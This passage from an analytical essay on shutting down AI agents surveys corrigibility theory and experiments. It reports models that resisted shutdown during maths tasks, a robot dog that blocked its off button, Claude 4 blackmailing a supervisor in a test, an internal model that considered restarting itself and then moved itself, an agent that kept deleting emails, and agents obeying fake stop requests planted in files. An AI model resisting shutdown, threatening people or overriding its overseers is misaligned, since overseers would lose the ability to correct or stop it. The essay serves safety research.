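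Most of the cases support this second approach. The chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order, the database needs batches, and the clinic needs its telephone line diverted. At Lac-Mégantic, refusing the stop would have left the fire burning, and the Cruise taxi needed a check on its next movement. The Underground does restrict passengers' ability to stop a train between stations, but the train still stops at a better place a few minutes later.

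Flight is the clearest exception. Cutting an airliner's fuel when a timer runs out could crash it, so the controlled stop has to end in a landing, however long that takes. The same reasoning applies to any system that keeps someone alive from second to second when nothing else can take over, such as a ventilator with no manual mode. Designers can often avoid the problem by separating the agent from the function. If an AI system adjusts the ventilator's settings, a stop command can remove the AI and leave the machine running at the last settings a doctor approved. Without that fallback, a check on whether to stop is justified, though perhaps the agent should not be running the ventilator at all.

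In the Lac-Mégantic accident, the engine's role in holding the train depended on how one man had set and tested the brakes that evening, so a shutdown sequence written in advance would not have included it. Agents that choose their own steps will often create dependencies like this. The system therefore has to provide some information at the moment of the stop. For example, it could list what currently depends on the agent, such as a disabled backup or an open payment, as the agent shuts down. Someone then has to read the list and act on it, and at Nantes, where the train was parked, there was a little over an hour to do so.

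Stopping many trains or agents at once can create a separate problem. The halt at Holland Park also left another train standing in the tunnel behind. A hospital that could safely stop any one of its agents might not have enough staff to take over from all of them in the same minute. A limit on how many agents one command can stop immediately would be a safety check on the stop command itself, and a reasonable one, provided that the operator can still stop the agent doing the damage first.

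## Whether the agent should judge a shutdown command itself

The agent can also check a stop command itself, weighing it against everything it knows and shutting down only if it agrees. This has some appeal after an accident like Lac-Mégantic, because an agent that chose its own steps may be the only one that knows about a disabled backup or an unfinished payment.

But the bookkeeper wants to stop her agent because it misread a folder name. If the agent judges her command by its own beliefs about that folder, it will conclude that the deletions are correct and her command is a mistake.

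If the bookkeeper can cut the power or revoke the agent's passwords, she doesn't need the agent to agree. Its attitude matters when the agent could interfere with those measures, or when the stop will go badly without its help.

### Why a goal gives an agent a reason to resist

Most of the theory goes back to *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, which sets four criteria for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve people's ability to shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

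Soares and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility. A formula gives each outcome a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest average score. Such an agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. If its formula counts paid invoices, for example, it has a reason to resist because being switched off would lower its score. Language models don't run on an explicit formula, so the results apply to them only as far as training has made them behave as if they did.

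Suppose an invoice agent expects 100 points for finishing its work and 60 for shutting down on command, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it averages 80 points. If it disables the button, which uses 10 points' worth of effort, it gets 90. Its designer might therefore raise the reward for shutting down to 140. Leaving the button alone then averages 120, but provoking someone into pressing it, with the same effort, yields 130. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. They warn that an agent with too large a reward for shutdown might do harm on purpose so that its programmers will press the button.

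A designer could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues expect this to fail, because an agent that still benefits from deception will look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. In their view, programmers shouldn't build a system that searches for ways around them, even if they expect the search to fail.

### Making the agent indifferent

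In the example, a shutdown reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives. That balance wouldn't last, because the value of the remaining work changes as the agent goes along. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, devised a correction that keeps the two sides equal. Let $U_N$ score the agent's normal work and $U_S$ score how well it shuts down. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action $a$, the agent receives $U_S$ plus

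$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down on command and won't give up any of that total to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, however, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain nobody ever would.

This correction has some odd results. An agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a stop command, because the correction compensates the agent in advance for a bad shutdown. The agent may also try to "manage the news". In the paper's example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown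 button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the correction gives it the same 10 if the button is pressed. The agent therefore expects 10 points instead of 5 and builds the arm, even though the arm benefits nobody.

A related idea works better for the narrower problem of what a learning agent picks up from past interruptions. If people keep stopping a warehouse robot near the loading bay, it might learn to avoid the bay. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 how to prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises their result as showing that "off-policy" learning methods can find the same best policy as they would have without interruptions, within certain limits on how often the interruptions occur. Roughly, these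 methods rate an action by the best that could follow it, even if the robot did something else next. The result doesn't deal with an agent that works out by reasoning that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

### Making the agent unsure

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give the agent a reason to accept a shutdown. In their off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

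Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does better by bypassing such a human, however confident it is. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action was bad, so shutting down loses nothing of value to her.

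The answer changes when the human can make mistakes. Suppose the action has a 0.95 probability of being good and a 0.05 probability of being bad, and the human chooses wrongly a fifth of the time whether it is good or bad. Acting without asking now yields 8.5, while deferring yields 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, so the robot overrides her. With these probabilities, it would defer only to a human who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. With the original probabilities, it would defer to anyone who errs less than about 43% of the time, because it has more to learn from her.

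The robot decides whether to defer using its own estimate of the odds, which can be wrong. Suppose a fault makes it believe the probability is 0.95 when it is actually 0.6. It overrides the human and gets −2 on average, although deferring to the same fallible human would have yielded 3.2. Its reasoning about whether to defer is correct, but it started from a wrong belief, and wrong beliefs are a common reason for stopping an agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios of this type, in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The paper recommends looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions.

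Making the robot doubt everything wouldn't fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

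Their own argument for allowing an override uses the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. That is surely right, but the car doesn't have to assess anyone's reasoning during the trip, because the manufacturer can put the switch out of a toddler's reach or give control of it to a parent.

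The game also assumes that the human can tell whether the proposed action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave varying what she knows to future work, but a small change to the example shows why it matters. Suppose deleting a folder is worth +10 if a backup exists and −20 if it doesn't, with odds of 0.6 and 0.4. The bookkeeper can't see the backup system, so she expects the deletion to be worth −2 and always stops it. The agent can see it, so whenever a backup exists, the agent bypasses her to get 10 instead of the 0 it would get by deferring. In this partially observable version of the game, a perfectly rational human and an agent that shares her goals still conflict over the switch.

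The agent could instead show her the backup and let her decide. She would need a way to check it independently, because a malfunctioning agent may be just as confident about a backup that doesn't exist.

### What it takes for people to stay in control

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) drop the assumption that the human is rational and ask what an agent must do for her to stay in control. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that a user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window after she does.

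Carey and Everitt define three conditions. Obedience means the agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to. Vigilance means the human gives that command whenever a shutdown would be better, given what she can observe, and the agent has to make sure she is in a position to do so. Caution means that shutting the agent down at any time does no harm on average. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ever stop it. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does the human no harm on average.

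They compare this with an agent that shuts down whenever it ought to, whether or not anyone has told it to. Such an agent might manipulate the user, ignore her instruction and still do what is best for her, because it has worked out what she wants. This is the ideal version of an agent that judges its own stop commands. But suppose the user changes her mind and now simply wants the chatbot to do as she says. In their model, the agent that relies on its own judgment then scores −1, while shutting it down would score 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent stays at least as good as a shutdown through every such change of mind only if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant. (The theorem leaves out changes that themselves make her less watchful.)

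They also use the framework to test earlier proposals. Armstrong's correction, in the form Soares and colleagues analysed, gives the agent no reason to keep any agents it creates stoppable. A later variant of indifference does give it a reason, but still gives it no reason to keep the human properly informed.

Vigilance and caution both depend on what the human values, and Carey and Everitt admit that an agent with a full account of those values would hardly need instructions. A designer can still make an agent fairly cautious without a full account, as the clinic does by having its telephone line forward calls to the nurse. Carey and Everitt say a shutdown should ideally return control to the user responsibly.

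### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to identify which assumptions cause the trouble. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose it believes the chance of a press is 50% in the first case, 10% in the second and 90% in the third. Thornley assumes six conditions, most of them mild. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and if it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one. It also doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

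From these conditions, Thornley proves that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it. A further theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one preference or the other. For example, an agent might be able to find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two outcomes or treats them as exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most six of those pairs, so it has a reason to tamper with the button in at least thirty.

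Thornley's proposed solution is to give up completeness. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If pistachio and mint had been exactly tied, they would prefer the mint once it had chips. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. Such an agent always picks the better of two short runs but chooses at random between a short run and a long one.

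Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent pursues its goals while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. This is attractive because it should hold even if training has gone badly wrong, for example if the agent only wants to make paperclips. The agent doesn't have to judge whether a shutdown is justified, because it has no stake in whether it is shut down.

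Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this behaviour. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed the shutdown. An agent played a series of rounds without being able to remember how long its earlier runs had been. For a coin of value $c$ in round $i$, it received

$$r = \lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

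where $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and $\lambda$ was 0.9. With two lengths available, the best coin in round two earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. Since it can't remember the first choice, the best it can do is to choose at random.

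On 200 test grids built from new designs, agents trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. They collected 74% and 75% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, a larger share than agents with an ordinary reward collected. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 for neutrality and a perfect 1 for usefulness. The results suggest the training carries over to new grids, but none of these agents had any real way to resist a shutdown. Cullen and colleagues call for experiments in larger and more realistic environments.

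Critics have asked whether incomplete preferences would make an agent behave foolishly. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that such agents choose strategies strictly worse than others open to them. Some philosophers also worry that a series of trades could lead the agent to pay for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. As long as this works, it matters little to an engineer whether philosophers would call it rational.

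A bigger limitation is that Thornley addresses only shutdown, not the rest of corrigibility. An agent that ignores its chances of being shut down has no obvious reason to repair a broken stop button, and in an office, failing to repair it could matter as much as resisting shutdown. Thornley describes the proposal as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown.

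### Absolute priority

Another approach is to make obedience outrank everything else. Suppose an agent adds a score for obeying a stop command to a score for its task, and loses 1,000 points if it disobeys. If it expects 1,200 points from finishing the task, it will carry on. If the penalty is a million points, it will still carry on when it expects more than a million from the task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, conclude that no finite difference in score is enough and that obedience needs lexical priority. This means the agent compares its options on obedience first and uses the task score only to choose between equally obedient options, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match.

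The preference also has to depend on the instruction. If people say "shut down", the agent should prefer to be off, and if they say "don't shut down", it should prefer to stay on. Thornley's theorem would apply to an agent with a fixed preference for either. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard for agents to learn from preference data, the human comparisons between answers that developers commonly use in training. Their result therefore describes what an agent should prefer more than how to train it to do so.

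A finite penalty for ignoring a stop command can be enough if the task's value has a ceiling. If no task is worth more than 100 points, a penalty of 101 always outweighs the task when the agent knows what will happen. When the agent is uncertain, it might still accept a 10% chance of ignoring a stop command, an expected penalty of about 10 points, to gain 20 points. A penalty of a million points would limit the risk it accepts to one in 10,000, which may be good enough in practice.

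Lexical priority has the opposite problem. If no amount of work can make up for even a tiny drop in the chance of obeying, the agent should spend all its time testing its stop control instead of paying invoices. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would waste resources checking it repeatedly. It would be more sensible to give absolute priority to a rule against evading stop commands or discouraging people from giving them. Ordinary trade-offs could then govern how much effort goes into maintaining the control.

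One argument for putting obedience first is that it is easier for a designer to specify than a complete theory of good behaviour. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all human values. A firm's managers may disagree about which invoices the agent should pay and still agree that it should stop when they say so.

### When obeying would kill someone

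Suppose an agent operates a crane whose electromagnet is holding a steel beam above a worker. A supervisor who can't see the worker orders the agent to shut down. If the agent immediately cuts power to the magnet, the beam will fall on the worker. An agent that judged the command for itself could refuse and save the worker's life. Soares and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that is constructing a building, where stopping all its machinery immediately could endanger people nearby.

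But a designer who allows this refusal also allows every other refusal that rests on the same belief. Let $q$ be the share of such refusals in which obeying really would have killed someone. Each of those saves one life. Each mistaken refusal leaves a faulty agent running, at an average cost of $L$ lives. Refusals save lives overall only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If $L$ is a quarter, the agent needs to be right one time in five. If $L$ is nine, as it might be for an agent controlling a chemical plant, the agent needs to be right nine times in ten. A malfunctioning agent is unlikely to be that reliable, because false beliefs about danger are among the faults that make people want to stop it. Anyone who wanted to keep the agent running could also feed it a false report of a worker under the beam.

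A better definition of stopping resolves most such cases. The crane can lower the beam clear of the worker and then cut its power, as in a category 1 stop, and a backup battery on the magnet would make even a sudden power cut safe. While the beam comes down, the agent can tell the supervisor about the worker. People still decide whether the agent stops, and it uses what it knows to decide how.

Occasionally there will be no time to lower the beam and no battery, and an obedient agent would then let someone die whom an agent with good judgment would have saved. The reason to accept this risk is that, as Thornley notes, people can't yet check whether an agent has learned the right lesson from its training, so they can't tell in advance which agents have good judgment. Carey and Everitt point out that users sometimes make harmful requests and that designers must then limit users' control. For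 a crane, the designer could build that limit into the magnet's own controls, where the agent's beliefs can't affect it.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown is weaker than it looks. People want different shutdown behaviour in different circumstances, and it isn't obvious that resisting is always bad. The paper focuses on arguments that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Those arguments concern agents that would continue towards catastrophe after someone asked them to stop.

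Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't describe an agent that has been asked to shut down, because it concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. A request is also evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that hears one should become more worried. And an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button after a request, so one of the theorem's conditions fails.

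This is persuasive for emphatic warnings of catastrophe, because even a small chance of one would outweigh almost any unfinished work. It is less reassuring for an ordinary stop in an office. In the earlier example with a fallible human, the robot initially puts the chance that its action is harmful at 5%. If she presses the switch, its estimate rises to about 17%, but it still expects to gain 4.8 points by carrying on. It would therefore prefer not to stop, even after giving her view the weight it thinks she deserves.

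Thorstad makes a related objection to Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who show that agents may well avoid shutdown in situations unlike their training, on the assumption that every reward function consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely. Thorstad replies that modern agents generalise from experience, so an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that another well-known set of results, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, describes a threat that feasible technical solutions could remove. These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, but a designer choosing where to put the check on a stop command only needs to think resistance is possible.

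Thorstad also objects to how much value the proposed solutions give up. In the grid worlds, an agent can often collect more coins by delaying its shutdown, and the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained pass up that opportunity about half the time. If a short run is worth 2 and a long run 4, a perfectly neutral agent averages 3, which is 1 less than it would get by always choosing the long run. If the long run is worth 100, the agent averages 51 and loses 49, and the loss keeps growing without limit as the long run's value rises. Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. They chose the measure because an agent that maximised its total would prefer longer runs, and might then resist being switched off.

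The drawback might be small for the bookkeeper's agent, because the firm can decide how long the agent runs. It could be larger for a warehouse robot, which might have no reason to recharge its battery.

### Agents that seek shutdown

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to bring about their own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go much further and propose making shutdown the agent's final goal. People would control the off button, and the agent would do useful work to get them to press it.

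One advantage of this goal is that if an agent found a way to escape human control, it would use its freedom to shut itself down. Its makers would then learn of a dangerous ability without anyone coming to harm.

An agent that wants to be shut down might threaten people or do damage to make them press the button, an obvious risk that Soares and colleagues identified. Goldstein and Robinson conclude that the problem is not so serious. Putting the button within the agent's easy reach would reduce the risk, because the agent would have no need to threaten anyone, but it would also have no reason to work. The designer therefore has to keep the button out of reach, which restores the motive for manipulation. The proposal seems better suited to testing a powerful agent in a closed environment than to running a firm's accounts.

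### What developers ask of their models

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibits them from pursuing goals such as self-preservation and evading shutdown as ends in themselves. That rule wouldn't be enough by itself, because Soares and colleagues were worried about an agent that avoids shutdown only to finish its work.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows a model to object openly to a decision to stop or retrain it, and to decline to help with something it considers wrong. It forbids the model to lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to avoid a shutdown.

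Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without detecting them, and that people can't yet verify a model's motives well enough to trust it to decide when to resist. The company doesn't claim that the people giving the command will always be right, and it accepts that a model which never resists will sometimes comply when resisting would have been right.

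## What AI agents do when told to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how their models should respond to a stop command. The actual response depends on the model, the command's wording and its position in the conversation.

An agent that keeps working after someone types "stop" may be prioritizing its task over the command. It may also be uncertain what the message requires or whether it is genuine. It's also possible that the message hasn't reached the model yet. The bookkeeper couldn't tell from her screen which had happened, because the deletions would continue in each case.

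### A shutdown during a maths test

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials.

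According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. That isn't very surprising, since they had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user's message also told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to comply even if the shutdown interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction to comply had priority over "literally any other instruction".

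The original study also recorded more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, according to a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety. This finding is awkward because a firm would normally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The instruction's position may also explain why accounts of the study give different peak rates. Munirathinam reports a peak of 97% even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, far above the 72% in Thorstad's summary of the user-message trials.

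Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that clearer instructions removed the resistance to shutdown. According to Thorstad, they kept the instruction that gave shutdown priority and added that the model should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Three leading models then stopped resisting altogether, even when the instructions warned that a more capable system would replace them. The added explanation probably mattered because a model in this test obeyed by carrying on with its task, so one that was willing to shut down might not have known what to do.

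The replication published by BlueDot supports this reply. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the original system prompt, compared with 23.4% in the original study. It resisted in none of 100 runs with the DeepMind wording, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so it can't show which change caused the drop.

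Thorstad gives four reasons not to read the study as evidence that AI agents would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was one task in one study, most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions helped. The first reason is sound for catastrophes, but a firm mostly wants to stop agents that are doing modest harm without recognising it. The third leaves out o4-mini, which resisted fairly often in the system-prompt trials. Clearer instructions help only if somebody writes them before the agent starts, because the bookkeeper is unlikely to think of the right wording while her files are disappearing.

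An agent may also keep working both because its instructions are unclear and because it has a preference for finishing. When it is unclear which of two instructions comes first, the model still has to do something, and Grok 4 usually continued with the maths.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later, physical version of the test, in which a language model steered a robot dog around a room containing a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced this resistance but didn't eliminate it in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the real robot resisted less. The model had time to interfere because the button took effect only at the robot's next action. An emergency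 stop that met the machinery standard would have overridden the model's control of the robot.

### Stop requests during ordinary programming work

In *ShutdownMod*, which provides the broadest evidence on newer models, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of half-finished programming work and looked at what each model did next. The work came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, 150 tasks and sessions, six requests and ten points of interruption.

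The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. In these tests, the models' instructions identified a trusted operator, listed actions for stopping, postponing or refusing, and offered a way to check the signature on a request. In an earlier round on the two benchmarks, the same requests arrived as plain text without any of this, and the models failed to stop about 12% of the time, compared with about 2% with the fuller instructions.

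| Model | SWE-bench, prepared | SWE-bench, plain text | Terminal-Bench, prepared | Terminal-Bench, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
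| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The signature check may not explain all of the improvement, because the preparation also told each model in advance that an operator might stop it and gave it a definite way to comply, much as the DeepMind wording did in the maths test. On Terminal-Bench, the models' most common stated reason for continuing was doubt about whether the request was genuine, but they used the check in few of the responses that expressed doubt.

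The wording of the request also made a large difference. With the preparation, the models were most likely to stop when they read that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, which removes the reason to finish. "Stop now, please" was least effective on the developers' sessions, where Qwen ignored it 18% of the time. Without the preparation, the least effective request was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must stop immediately. The models failed to obey it in 21% of tests on one benchmark and 31% on the other. Some treated it as a deadline for finishing the task. In one of the tests with the preparation, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

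A model shows a preference for finishing most clearly when it confirms that a stop request is genuine and still carries on. This happened in about 0.9% of all tests on the developers' sessions, and less often on the benchmarks. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. These figures include some harmless cases, since about a fifth of the failures on the developers' sessions came from models that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

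So doubt and confusion probably account for more failures than a settled preference for finishing, at least with these models. The evidence is incomplete, because the model gave no reason in about half of the SWE-bench failures, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Biyani and colleagues also recorded only the response to a single request and blocked any further commands, so their results don't show whether a second "stop" would have worked, or how much a model would have done before receiving it.

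Another worry is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, had much more trouble recognising the developers' sessions as tests than the benchmark tasks. But the failure rate on those sessions fell between the rates on the two benchmarks, so these results don't clearly show that more realistic tests bring out more resistance.

### Noticing a stop and obeying it

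Munirathinam tested separately whether a model notices a stop command and whether it obeys. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, had to check a server's health by running a few commands. After the first or second command, a halt instruction arrived either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The models didn't stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They never mentioned the halt when it was in the output. When it was in the conversation, they always mentioned it, but only after running the additional commands.

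Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same set-up, where the halt appeared in the command's output. So not all models share the failure, and newer ones may do better. The task was also short and harmless, so a model could finish it before the halt made much difference. A halt would matter more during a runaway deletion, but an agent that misunderstands its task may see the deletion as equally harmless.

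A model that ignores a stop request in a command's output may be working as intended. Attackers hide instructions in files and web pages, so developers train models to treat such text as information rather than orders. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, some of the models that most reliably obeyed genuine stop requests also stopped for fake ones planted in files. The remedy is to send real stop requests by another route rather than make models more obedient to whatever they read.

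A partial stop adds a difficulty because the agent has to abandon one part of its plan and keep the rest. The bookkeeper might write, "Leave the invoices alone, but finish sorting the receipts." *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to a request, revised it or withdrew part of it midway. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new request. It would be safer for the bookkeeper to halt everything and then restart the agent with only the receipts.

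### When an agent learns that a shutdown is coming

In some experiments, the agent discovers that someone plans to switch it off or replace it, but nobody tells it to stop. Thorstad recounts a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

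This kind of behaviour seems much rarer in more ordinary scenarios. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in everyday workplace situations that contained no harmful request and always offered a safe way forward. In one, a hospital's AI system is slow to summarise patient records while an ambulance is on its way, and it could speed things up by sending the records to an outside service. The models took a risky action in 20.9% of cases on average. The rate was 15.8% in scenarios built around resisting shutdown or restrictions, and 26.0% in scenarios that tempted the model to take a shortcut. Blackmail was the rarest risky action, at 0.3%.

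The 15.8% is the share of those scenarios in which a model did something risky, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, not the share of stop commands that models refused. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate is comparatively low because developers have focused on shutdown in safety training.

By contrast, *AM-Bench* (2026) found that threats to an agent's continued existence or its goals tended to produce more misbehaviour than other threats across 35 scenarios and ten models. Misbehaviour of all kinds ranged from almost none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to an average of 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AM-Bench* cautions that its set of scenarios is limited. The two studies also built their scenarios differently, so how shutdown ranks among other pressures may depend mostly on how researchers write the scenarios.

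IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from real use that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat channel that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging for an outside job to restart it, but dropped the idea. It then wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents worse.

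The assistant was open about its plans, and the researcher may well have been grateful. But the assistant had time to prepare only because it could read the channel containing the shutdown plan. A firm that means to shut down an agent it no longer trusts should discuss the shutdown where the agent can't read it.

### The agent that kept deleting emails

Summer Yue gave her email agent two kinds of instruction, and they seem to have failed for different reasons. The first was to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had followed this for weeks in a small test inbox, but by Yue's account it later lost the instruction rather than refusing to wait. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

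The second kind was the series of stop messages she sent from her phone. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reports that the assistant ignored them, and the AI Incident Database also records repeated commands to stop. But "ignored" could mean either that the model read the messages and carried on or that it never received them. No published account includes a log of when the messages reached the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it refused to stop.

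The stop messages probably reached the model late. The agent was deleting emails very quickly, perhaps many in a single step, and according to OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary message doesn't interrupt a step already under way. The messages may instead have reached the model in time and had no effect, as in Munirathinam's trials.

If an agent can lose the instruction "wait for my approval" when the software shortens a long conversation, it can lose "stop" the same way. It might obey at first, then resume the old task once the message is gone. The software should therefore record a stop outside the conversation and keep it in force until somebody lifts it, just as a factory's emergency stop button stays latched until somebody releases it.

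### Telling the explanations apart

A firm can often tell from its own records which explanation applies. It can start by checking when the stop command entered the model's input. If the agent's next action began before that, the command arrived too late to prevent it, and neither better training nor clearer wording would have helped. The firm needs to deliver the command faster or have the agent work in smaller steps so that it reads new messages more often.

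If the model received the stop command and carried on, the firm can replay the situation in a test environment with a request that is plainly genuine, names the task and explains how to stop. If the model then stops, the original message was probably unclear or not plainly genuine. Before the next run, the firm can give the agent a defined stop action, state that it takes priority over the task and provide a way to confirm who sent the command. A stop button could also attach a sentence saying that the firm no longer wants the work, which was the most effective message in the prepared tests.

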